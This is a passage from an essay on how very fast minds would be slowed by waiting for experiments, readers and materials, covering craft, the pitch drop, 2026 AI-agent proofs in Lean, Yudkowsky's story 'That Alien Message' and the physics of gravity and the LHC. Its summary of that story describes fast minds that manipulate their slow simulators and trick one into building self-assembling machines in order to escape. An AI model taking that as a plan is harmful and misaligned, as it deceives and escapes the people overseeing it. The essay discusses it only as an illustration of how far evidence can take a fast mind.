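Human customers would want full-size furniture. If a kilo-em made it with a robot arm moving at human speed, each one-second stroke would last 17 subjective minutes. A chair that takes a joiner 40 hours would take the em more than four and a half subjective years, and a year of drying the wood first, if needed, would add a thousand more. The em could instead operate about a thousand arms in turn, giving each a subjective second of attention between strokes, or it could slow down to human speed and save the cost of running fast.

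Miniature workers could also saw full-size boards, if they had room to stand in the cut. Each stroke would cut a millionth of the area that a human stroke does and take a thousandth of the time, so a thousand of them would saw as fast as one joiner. Hollowing out a bowl as fast as one person would take a million of them, because each stroke would remove only a billionth of the volume.

### What a craftsman needs from the material

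A fast mind that only wanted furniture could leave the work to automatic machines, but many people practise a craft partly for the work itself. In *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968), David Pye, a furniture maker and professor of furniture design, described such work as the workmanship of risk, in which the quality of the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care throughout the job. He contrasted it with the workmanship of certainty, as in mass production, where the result is settled before the work begins. He gave writing with a pen as an example of the first and modern printing as an example of the second.

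The sociologist Richard Sennett, in *The Craftsman* (2008), emphasizes what people learn from materials that resist them. He repeats the common estimate that becoming a master carpenter or musician takes about ten thousand hours of practice. In a miniature workshop, a kilo-em could complete those hours in ten calendar hours. With a full-size robot arm, the same practice would take more than 1,100 subjective years.

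A simulated workshop would be faster to build than a miniature one, and its oak could have realistic cells at any scale. Work there could still involve risk by Pye's definition. A programmer could give each virtual board knots and hidden cracks and remove the undo button, so that a careless cut would ruin a month's work. The cabinetmaker would need the same care and dexterity as with real oak, and could become very good at the craft.

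Sennett gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. An architect in the book explains that repeatedly drawing a site by hand fixes it in the mind in a way that computer drawing does not. Sennett also criticises the planners of Peachtree Center in Atlanta, who designed pavement cafés on computers without properly accounting for the city's heat. The cafés looked pleasant on the screen but were too hot to sit in for much of the day.

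The Atlanta example is a serious objection to relying on simulation for things people will use. Somebody would still have to check a virtual chair against real ones, as with the simulated liver. The architect's complaint may be weaker, because a fast mind could draw the virtual site by hand as often as it liked. A good simulation might therefore be enough for an em that wanted absorbing, difficult work, but an em that wanted to understand oak itself would need real boards and would sometimes have to wait for them.

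### Waiting for the tenth drop

Shrinking the apparatus can also make a process slower. The best-known slow experiment began in 1927, when Thomas Parnell, a physicist at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, poured heated pitch into a glass funnel with a sealed stem. He wanted to show that pitch, which shatters under a hammer, is a very thick liquid. He let it settle for three years before cutting the stem, and the first drop fell eight years later.

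*The pitch drop experiment* (Stephenson, 2014) reports that the ninth drop of pitch came to rest on the eighth in April 2014 and broke off twelve days later, when the experiment's custodian tried to change the beaker underneath. There were still only nine drops in June 2026 (Christy, 2026, *In 1927 a Brisbane physics professor melted a lump of tar*). A kilo-em that started waiting for the tenth drop when the ninth broke off would have waited more than 12,000 subjective years by then.

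A miniature funnel would make the wait much longer. In the formula that Edgeworth and colleagues use, the flow of pitch is proportional to the fourth power of the stem's diameter. At a thousandth of the size, the flow would fall by a factor of a trillion, but each drop would need only a billionth as much pitch, so it would take a thousand times longer to form. In the cabinetmaker's formula, n is minus one, and eight years would become 8,000 years, or eight million subjective years. Even then the drop would probably not fall, because surface tension would hold such a light drop to the stem.

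Heating the pitch would help much more. Edgeworth and colleagues cite measurements in which pitch was about 3,200 times more viscous at 9°C than at 30°C. Stephenson found that the tenth drop was forming unusually quickly and suspected the hot halogen lamps in the display case, which staff then replaced with cooler ones. A researcher who only wanted to know the pitch's viscosity would not have to wait for a drop, since Stephenson calculated it from six months of time-lapse film.

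But anyone who wants to see a drop fall from Parnell's funnel at room temperature has to wait. John Mainstone looked after the experiment for 52 years and never saw a drop fall, though he stayed up to watch for one in April 1979, as Stafford recounts in *The waiting game*. A camera set up for the eighth drop in 2000 missed it because of a power cut. Scientific American puts the fall at about a tenth of a second, which would be about 100 subjective seconds for a kilo-em.

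## Mathematics: work that needs no instrument

A mathematician can prove a theorem without waiting for a physical experiment. To show that there are infinitely many prime numbers, Euclid imagined a complete list of them, then multiplied them all together and added one. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the new number's prime factors must be missing from the list. Anyone can check these steps without measuring or building anything. If that takes a human five minutes, a mind with k = 1,000 needs 0.3 seconds.

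Long proofs take people much longer to check. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to the AI company Anthropic, a reviewer exposed a gap two months into the checking, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it. The corrected proof came out in May 1995. For a kilo-em, the wait since June 1993 would have been 1,900 subjective years.

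Proof assistants such as Lean remove most of this delay. A mathematician writes the definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's programming language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. The author has to write out every step, including those a human reader would find obvious. Somebody must also check that the final statement is the theorem people had in mind, because Lean can't.

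Lean checks proofs quickly but not instantly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof containing 29,511 theorems, which 96 processor cores take 5 hours and 52 minutes to check from scratch. That is 244 subjective days for a kilo-em. Each theorem takes an average of a little over a minute on one core, or about 19 subjective hours. But the result is not physical feedback, because the rules already determine it and the kilo-em could go through the steps itself. It could also assume that the theorem was correct and start on the next one.

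### Three large proofs from 2026

In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they do. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

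OpenAI gave the problem to AI agents, which were copies of a language model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas from one group to another. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

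In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional advice from people about priorities. Their own forecasts were also far too long. On the fifth morning, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement in one branch of the proof was false. Within three hours, the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch. In a laboratory with week-long experiments, a similar correction would have taken at least a week.

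The longest of the three proofs concerns groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from "simple" groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes, and mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that they had a complete list of the finite simple groups. Their proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line version in Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Nine days later the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

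In all three projects, people could shorten the work by paying for more computing. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the output for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at a weaker model's public prices. A similar calculation for the Fermat proof gives about $300,000.

The 88 hours do not include the human mathematics the agents had learned from. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already suggested a way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge pursued it with the help of language models for about a year before solving a version of the Euler problem in August 2026. Fast minds would also start with a large stock of human ideas, but they might use it up quickly and then have to produce their own.

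### Ten thousand agents or one fast mind

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work, though the true figure is lower because many agents joined partway through. A single mind would need a speedup of k = 10,000 to live 100 years in the same time, and OpenAI's agents were each far slower than that. Together they wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, roughly a dozen times faster than a person speaks. This is a crude measure of the speed of thought, but it suggests that most of the 100 years came from the number of agents.

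Numbers and speed are interchangeable only if the work can be divided. Let W be the total hours of work in a project, and S the hours in its longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. One mind running k times faster than a human finishes in W/k hours. If n minds work side by side at human speed, the best they can do is:

**shortest time = the larger of W/n and S**

Suppose a proof needs 30,000 theorems that take an hour each, and the longest chain, in which each theorem depends on the one before, contains 400 of them. A thousand minds at human speed need at least 400 hours, and adding a hundred thousand more would not lower that minimum. One mind working 1,000 times faster than a human (k = 1,000) needs 30 hours. This is Amdahl's law again, with the chain in place of the instructions a computer has to carry out in sequence.

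In OpenAI's project, every chain of dependent ideas had to fit into 88 hours. At a dozen times the speed of speech, that is about six weeks of nonstop talking. Given what mathematicians already knew, the proof therefore did not require decades of following a single line of thought, though other problems might. These projects are good evidence that mathematics moves quickly when it doesn't have to wait for apparatus, but weak evidence of what one mind could do with a century of uninterrupted concentration.

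Agents working in parallel must also keep track of one another's work. Anthropic's agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me maintains a map of all the theorems and their dependencies, which agents can use to choose what to prove next. Even so, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

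A kilo-em working alone would not need to coordinate with anyone, but it would have to remember what it had proved up to thirty subjective years earlier. It might also miss ideas that a more varied group would find. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches. A lone kilo-em could imitate this by copying itself, although the copies would start with the same habits and favourite methods.

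### Waiting for readers

Human understanding has not sped up nearly as much as proof writing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to work on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he calls the computer-checked proof an extraordinary demonstration that adds nothing to the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct.

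People would also struggle to learn anything from Anthropic's files, which have no comments and use machine-made names. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 13 million lines would need about 18 years of full-time work. A kilo-em could read them in a day and a half of calendar time. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, would not accept the files in their present form. It already has around 3,000 open proposals for changes, and Buzzard reports that it does not accept reviews by AI.

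Researchers in many sciences have a similar problem at arXiv, a website where they post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. The site relies on volunteer moderators. In October 2026 it set a temporary limit of two papers a month per submitter while its staff work out new rules for authors who use AI. Under this limit, a kilo-em could submit one paper every 42 subjective years.

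Avasthi (2026) objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month, and notes that even rejected papers count toward the limit. The limit is strong evidence that submissions have outgrown moderators' attention. It is weaker evidence that moderators are holding back important mathematics, because the totals cover many fields and include both trivial and good papers. A fast mathematician could publish elsewhere, but would still need to find readers. Lean can't help much with this, because a theorem can have a correct proof and still interest no one.

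Deciding who deserves credit also takes time. OpenAI began its project on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. It later learned that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI recognised their priority on one version of the Euler problem and said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work before its release. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the wider question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

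Rumours would be more dangerous among very fast minds. If a kilo-em heard on Monday that somebody had solved a problem, it could work on that problem for 19 subjective years before the official announcement the following Monday. If people then took three months to decide who deserved the credit, the kilo-em would wait 250 subjective years for the decision.

A community of kilo-em mathematicians could avoid most of these delays by writing for one another. They could referee papers at their own speed, and their monthly seminar would take place every 44 calendar minutes. They could choose their own favourite problems instead of relying on a list that humans had made famous. They would have to wait only when they wanted humans to understand or admire the results. A lone fast mathematician might find it hard to know whether a theorem mattered to anyone else.

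### Whether mathematics can run out

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) is the usual reason for thinking that mathematics will never run out. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems. If a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer program could list, then there is a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

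Gödel used numbers as codes for statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. This let him construct a statement, G, that is true exactly if the system contains no proof of G. If the system could prove G, it could also confirm by arithmetic that the proof existed, and so disprove G. A consistent system cannot do both, so G has no proof and is therefore true. J. Barkley Rosser later constructed a slightly more complicated statement that a consistent system can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can add such a statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system then has an undecidable statement of its own.

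In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson considered whether life could survive forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He proposed that minds could think more and more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer, and so live for an infinite subjective time on a finite supply of energy. He took Gödel to have shown that pure mathematics is inexhaustible, because any finite set of axioms leaves some meaningful questions unanswered, and he hoped that physics and astronomy were inexhaustible too.

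Dyson was right that mathematics is inexhaustible in the sense that Gödel proved. No single computer program can correctly answer every question about whole numbers, so mathematicians will never have a method that makes all further thought unnecessary. This is a stronger result than an endless supply of truths, which anyone can produce by counting (one plus one is two, two plus one is three, and so on). But it doesn't make the remaining questions worth answering. Somebody who kept adding Gödel's statements as axioms would soon be following a routine, and could continue for a thousand subjective years without learning anything interesting.

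Some undecidable questions are more natural. One is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle it, and mathematicians have argued for decades over whether to look for new axioms that would. But Gödel's theorem does not guarantee an endless supply of such questions. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what makes any activity worthwhile, which is not a matter of logic.

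A branch of mathematics can run out of things to discover. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five "sporadic" simple groups, which belong to none of the infinite families, in the 1860s and 1870s. Zvonimir Janko found another in 1965, and in 1980 Robert Griess constructed the largest, known as the Monster. The classification of finite simple groups proves that there are exactly 26 sporadic groups, so a fast mind that loved looking for them would have none left to find.

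The Monster also led to new work, because mathematicians noticed an unexpected connection between it and modular functions, from a distant part of mathematics. Richard Borcherds proved the main conjecture about this connection, and physicists have since explored possible links with black holes. Finished projects in mathematics have often produced new ones. This history is better evidence than Gödel's theorem that a mind could keep finding interesting work there, although nobody can prove that the pattern will continue.

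The supply of mathematical work would last much longer for one fast mind than for many. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that about a hundred mathematicians wrote the original classification over several decades. If each spent thirty years on it, the total was 3,000 years of work, which would occupy one kilo-em for three calendar years. Ten thousand kilo-ems would need another project of that size every two and a half hours to stay busy. Famous problems would be even scarcer. By Quanta Magazine's count, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still unsolved when OpenAI's agents solved one in less than four days.

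### Chess, software, novels and philosophy

Several other activities need no laboratory, but their feedback comes from different places. The calendar times below are rough guesses for typical cases, apart from the average for Lean:

| Activity | Feedback | Calendar time | As a kilo-em experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Lean checks the proof | 69 seconds | 19 hours |
| Chess against a human | The opponent moves | 3 minutes | 2 days |
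| Writing software | A computer runs a test | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Writing software | Customers try it for a month | 1 month | 83 years |
| Writing a novel | A human reads it | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Philosophy | A human colleague replies | 1 week | 19 years |

Chess is the closest to mathematics, because the rules determine who has won. Two kilo-ems could play a four-hour game in 14 seconds of calendar time, and a player without an opponent could play against a copy. The number of possible positions is finite but too large for any player to exhaust. A player might still get bored, since every game has the same pieces and the same aim.

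Hanson imagines very fast software developers who might work on one system all their lives, alone or in a small team. At k = 1,000, a seventy-year career lasts less than 26 calendar days. If the programming language and the surrounding software changed once a month, the developer might never have to deal with an update. That could save considerable work. Moving Anthropic's Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, for example, meant repairing 5,672 files individually. A lone developer would also avoid the duplication that Anthropic's agents produced.

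The drawback is that the developer could retire before any human had used the system for a month. This might not matter much for a proof checker or a compiler, because the developer could specify in advance exactly what it had to do. But it would matter a great deal for a hospital's booking system, since nurses and patients often discover what they need only by using a version that doesn't work for them. Hanson's lifelong developers would therefore do best on software that has a precise specification or whose users are as fast as they are.

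Novelists can judge much of their own work by rereading it, so a kilo-em novelist could write and revise at full speed for as long as it had something to write about. Other kilo-ems could read the drafts at the same speed. One who wrote for humans would have to wait for their reactions, and might find that human life supplied new material very slowly, since human fashions and slang would barely change during its career.

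Philosophers mostly test their ideas against arguments, and a fast philosopher could think of many objections without leaving its desk. But these tests are less reliable than Lean's. On the last day of Anthropic's Fermat project, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma based on an argument. Another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a particular case. Philosophers can seldom settle a disagreement by calculation, and copies of the same philosopher would probably find the same bad arguments convincing. If a kilo-em philosopher made a mistake in a paper, it might spend 19 subjective years building on it before the first human colleague replied.

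## Physics with little data: the falling apple and the Higgs boson

A fast-thinking physicist can use experiments to settle arguments that an equally fast philosopher cannot, but has to wait for the results. The obvious remedy is to do fewer experiments and think much harder about each one. People disagree about how well this could work, and the best-known optimistic argument comes from a short story.

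### A message at one bit per second

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the fast minds are human. The average IQ in their world is 140, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than in ours. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one at a time, about once a second. The changes can be read as ones and zeros, and they form a message that stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.

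Almost everyone on Earth who can help works on it. They find that the bits come in groups of 32, that the groups form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, and that neighbouring groups tend to be similar, like neighbouring points in a picture. Then nothing more arrives for ten years.

By the end of that time, two theories are left. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system in which each cell changes by simple rules that depend on its neighbours. To avoid fooling themselves, the physicists show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

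When the stars start again, the first 128 bits are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories, none of which predicted anything like the new grid. The objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly. The third grid, another ten years later, shows how the motion is changing, and the physicists have to revise their equations substantially. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as everyone expected.

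Slow and rather stupid aliens turn out to be running our universe as a simulation. Humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet, and trick somebody into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from the aliens' first attempts at conversation. If alien days are as long as ours, the humans have a k of about 60 billion, and the ten years between grids last about five thousandths of an alien second.

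Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used the evidence extremely inefficiently. The story makes this believable, since the humans work on a single picture for ten years and arrive at a good theory of a completely foreign kind of space. But they can't decide between that theory and its rival until they get the next two minutes of data. They also learn much of their alien physics by reading about experiments the aliens had already done at their own speed.

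### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but thinks humans have come nowhere near it. The limit is that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose a physicist has eight equally likely theories, each of which predicts whether the next star will brighten or dim. If four predict each outcome, the observation rules out half of the probability whatever happens. If only one theory predicts that the star will dim, a dimming would rule out the other seven, but there is only a one-in-eight chance of it. Much more probably the star brightens, which rules out just one theory. If p is the total probability of the theories that predict brightening, then:

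**expected share of the probability ruled out = 2p(1 − p)**

This is 50% when p is a half, 22% when p is seven eighths, and zero when every theory predicts the same outcome. Three ideal bits could therefore reduce eight theories to one, and twenty could reduce a million to one. Four million ideal bits could pick out one theory from more theories than anyone could ever list.

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of how to use such bits. It starts with every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program has an initial probability that halves for every extra bit of length, and programs that give the wrong output are discarded. The remaining programs predict what comes next, with more weight for the shorter ones. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs infinite computing power, but it gives a rough idea of what is possible. A theory that takes 10,000 bits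 to write down needs about 10,000 bits of good evidence to become more probable than its rivals, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story's most famous claim, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be directly considering the theory as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as the leading one. Detecting acceleration takes at least three frames, because two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed has changed.

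In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long reply. One objection is that the millions of bits in a video are mostly repetition. The first few frames might reveal solid objects, three dimensions and steady acceleration, but the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. In the formula above, the repeated bits have p close to one. The aliens' later grids in the story also surprise almost no one.

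Second, too many theories fit. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or apples might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. Even if the mind guessed that masses attract each other, it couldn't tell how the force depends on distance, because the Earth's pull increases by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

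A video of two apples would look like evidence against Newton, because they fall side by side without appearing to attract each other. They do attract each other, but very weakly. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart:

**force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons**

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. The figure in titotal's post is about ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out this division, but the post's conclusion is still right. Alone in empty space, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the two would take 1.2 days to meet. If they fall one metre to the ground, the fall takes 0.45 seconds, and each apple moves sideways by about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A webcam pixel that covers half a millimetre is nearly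 200 million times wider than that.

More videos wouldn't solve this. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. The error might not average out either, because two apples close together change the flow of air around each other, which might make them drift together even without any gravitational attraction.

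To measure the gravitational pull between two objects in a room, an experimenter has to keep out the breeze. In 1798 Henry Cavendish hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire and placed a lead ball of about 158 kilograms near each of them. He kept the room closed and watched through telescopes from outside. The pull on each small ball was more than 50,000 times the pull between the apples, and it twisted the wire enough for Cavendish to measure.

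Even a kilo-em in Cavendish's place would have had to be patient. The rod took at least seven minutes to swing back and forth once, which is about five subjective days at k = 1,000. A stiffer wire would make it swing faster, but also twist less:

**angle of twist = turning force × period² / (4π² × moment of inertia)**

Halving the period of a torsion balance cuts its twist to a quarter. Building a smaller balance with the same shape and materials doesn't help, because the turning force and the moment of inertia both shrink with the fifth power of length, so the twist for a given period stays the same. A more sensitive detector could read the smaller angle, and extra thought would help in designing one.

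### What readers said for the apple

One of the good replies to titotal's post was that the fall is the least interesting part of the video. Shadows, reflections and drops of water on the apple's skin all contain information about light, and a theory of light might lead to relativity, as it did for Einstein. This is probably the most promising route, but a webcam records only the brightness of three broad bands of colour at each point, which is much less information than a spectrum.

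Some readers also questioned why Newton's theory should be the default. Both theories predict the same motion for the apple, so the frames aren't evidence for one over the other, and a mind that had spent subjective centuries on curved geometry might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. Newton's theory is much easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions regardless of how long they take to compute. Any sensible mind would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, so an unseen planet isn't an absurd hypothesis. In three dimensions, an inverse-square attraction is also one of the first things to try.

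The comments also raised the most serious difficulty. To predict the pixels, a theory needs both a law of gravity and a description of the camera, the light, the apple and the setting. That description is probably far longer than the law, so a program with the wrong law and a simpler description of the camera could easily be shorter overall. titotal's own pictures of the apple and the grass illustrate the problem, since both were computer graphics made without Newton's law or Einstein's.

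So Yudkowsky may be right that a mind able to examine an enormous number of theories would have general relativity among them. But after three frames it would have almost no reason to favor general relativity over the others, and it could not safely build anything that depended on that choice.

### Inventing a theory and having grounds for it

Einstein's work shows how different these two steps are. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, so he must have jumped to new axioms and then deduced their consequences. One jump came from imagining that a person in a falling lift would feel no weight. This partly supports Yudkowsky, because the decisive work needed almost no new measurements.

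General relativity relied on many earlier observations. Einstein started from the equations of electromagnetism, which summed up decades of laboratory work, and from the fact that all materials fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had checked to better than one part in ten million. Three frames of a falling apple show neither the laws of electromagnetism nor that different materials fall at the same rate.

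Einstein could test general relativity immediately against one known observation. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the discrepancy in 1859 using observations going back to 1697. Nobody could have collected those quickly, but by 1915 they were already on record, and Einstein calculated the right answer the same month he finished the theory. A fast mind would do well to start with old records, which it can read without waiting for new measurements.

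The bending of starlight by the Sun was a new prediction, so testing it took longer. Astronomers needed a total eclipse, clear weather and the ability to travel, and they didn't have all three until May 1919. A kilo-em that finished the theory in November 1915 would have waited about 3,500 subjective years for that eclipse.

Waiting matters more when most new ideas are wrong. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. They counted how often the models hit on answers that researchers had published only after the models' knowledge ended. Models that had seen more facts exactly once in training made more discoveries. But anything that leads a model to propose unseen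 statements also leads it to propose false ones. If γ is the average chance that a plausible new statement is true, then:

**discoveries per falsehood = γ / (1 − γ)**

If half of the plausible statements are true, the model produces one false statement for each true one. If a tenth are true, it produces nine. Thinking faster only produces more candidates, and somebody still has to test ten of them to find each true one. If the tests don't depend on one another, a laboratory can run all ten at once.

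### Models that have never heard of Einstein

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can invent such theories at all. Developers would train a language model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity. A model trained on modern text couldn't be tested this way, because its training data already includes the theory.

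Several groups have since tried something similar. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve Einstein-style breakthroughs?") (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes a model called Machina Mirabilis. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained it only on pre-1900 material, then gave it the main puzzles, including the falling lift and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the way physicists of the time wrote.

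Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on text written before 1931. They tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and found that it predicted those after 1930 less accurately, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. Given a few example programs in Python, a language created decades after its training data was written, it could write some correct ones of its own. This is real generalisation, although the examples supplied the new information. *Introducing talkie* raises Hassabis's question about relativity but reports no rediscovery of it.

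Keeping later information out of the training data is also hard. According to Zhang, the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, partly because some old documents have wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models mostly fail to recall events after their cutoff dates, but this doesn't rule out leaks, since they may just be bad at recalling anything. One of them, GPT-1900, gets 24% on a set of hard four-choice school science questions, which is no better than guessing.

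A second experiment shows how much hindsight can help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, for instance Einstein's account of moving bodies or the older one based on an aether. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names and 48% of the time when they didn't, and chance was 50%. Even without the names, it recognised relativity every time, because the formula identified the theory.

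The failures are weak evidence about what a fast mind could do, because the historical models are tiny by current standards and there may not be enough old text to train a good one. Zahavy's stronger claim, that language models are structurally unable to make Einstein's kind of jump, also looks doubtful after the mathematical results of 2026. Zhang reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers one of these results, the refutation of Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture, a genuine conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

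Mullainathan's own experiment is more relevant to the apple. He and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its answers, they found a different wrong law for each system. The model didn't learn the correct law even though it had good evidence about orbits.

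*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing AI on artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI can find simple theories in those worlds and rediscover old theories about ours, but can't find new ones, the remaining theories may be too complicated, or impossible to test with current instruments. For example, physicists could test the theory of the Higgs boson only with an enormous instrument.

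### Why the collider had to be large

In 1964 three groups of physicists proposed that a field fills all of space and gives some particles their mass. One of them, Peter Higgs, pointed out that the field should have its own particle. On 4 July 2012 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that two teams had found it with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Higgs was 35 when he predicted the particle and 83 at the announcement.

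The theory did not predict the particle's mass. In 1976 John Ellis, Mary K. Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos apologised to experimenters for having no idea what it was. Others later published dozens of predictions, and in 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich predicted about 126 GeV, close to the true figure of 125. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton has a mass of just under one.) At the time, though, nobody had a strong reason to prefer this prediction to the others, and nobody knew whether the particle existed.

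To make a particle of 125 GeV, a collider has to concentrate at least that much energy in one place. An earlier CERN collider, LEP, smashed electrons into their antiparticles. It would most easily have made a Higgs boson together with a Z particle, which has a mass of 91 GeV, so it needed at least 216 GeV. It reached 209 GeV before CERN closed it in 2000. Electrons are so light that they radiate energy whenever a magnet bends their path, and at LEP's top energy they lost about 3% of it on every lap.

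Protons lose far less, but they are made of smaller particles that share their energy. By 2012 the LHC was colliding protons at a total of 8,000 GeV, and a typical Higgs boson came from two fragments with a percent or two of the energy each. The magnets must be strong enough to keep such protons on a circular path:

**energy of a proton (GeV) = 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (metres)**

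The LHC's magnets can produce 8.3 tesla, and the bends have a radius of 2,800 metres, so each proton can reach about 7,000 GeV. With straight sections for the detectors and other equipment, the ring is 27 kilometres around. Ordinary iron magnets reach only about two tesla, so a ring that used them would have to be more than 100 kilometres around to reach the same energy.

Shrinking the workshop, as the miniature cabinetmaker does, would not work for the LHC. A ring a thousandth of the size would need magnets of 8,300 tesla to reach the same energy, while the strongest steady magnets anyone has built reach about 45. The pressure inside a magnet also grows with the square of the field, so it would be a million times greater than in the LHC.

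Energy alone was not enough. Only about one collision in three billion produced a Higgs boson, and only one Higgs boson in 440 decayed into two photons, one of the clearest signs of it. Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of photons, so the teams had to look for a small excess. The excess grows in proportion to the number of collisions, while random variation grows with its square root:

**strength of the signal ∝ √(number of collisions)**

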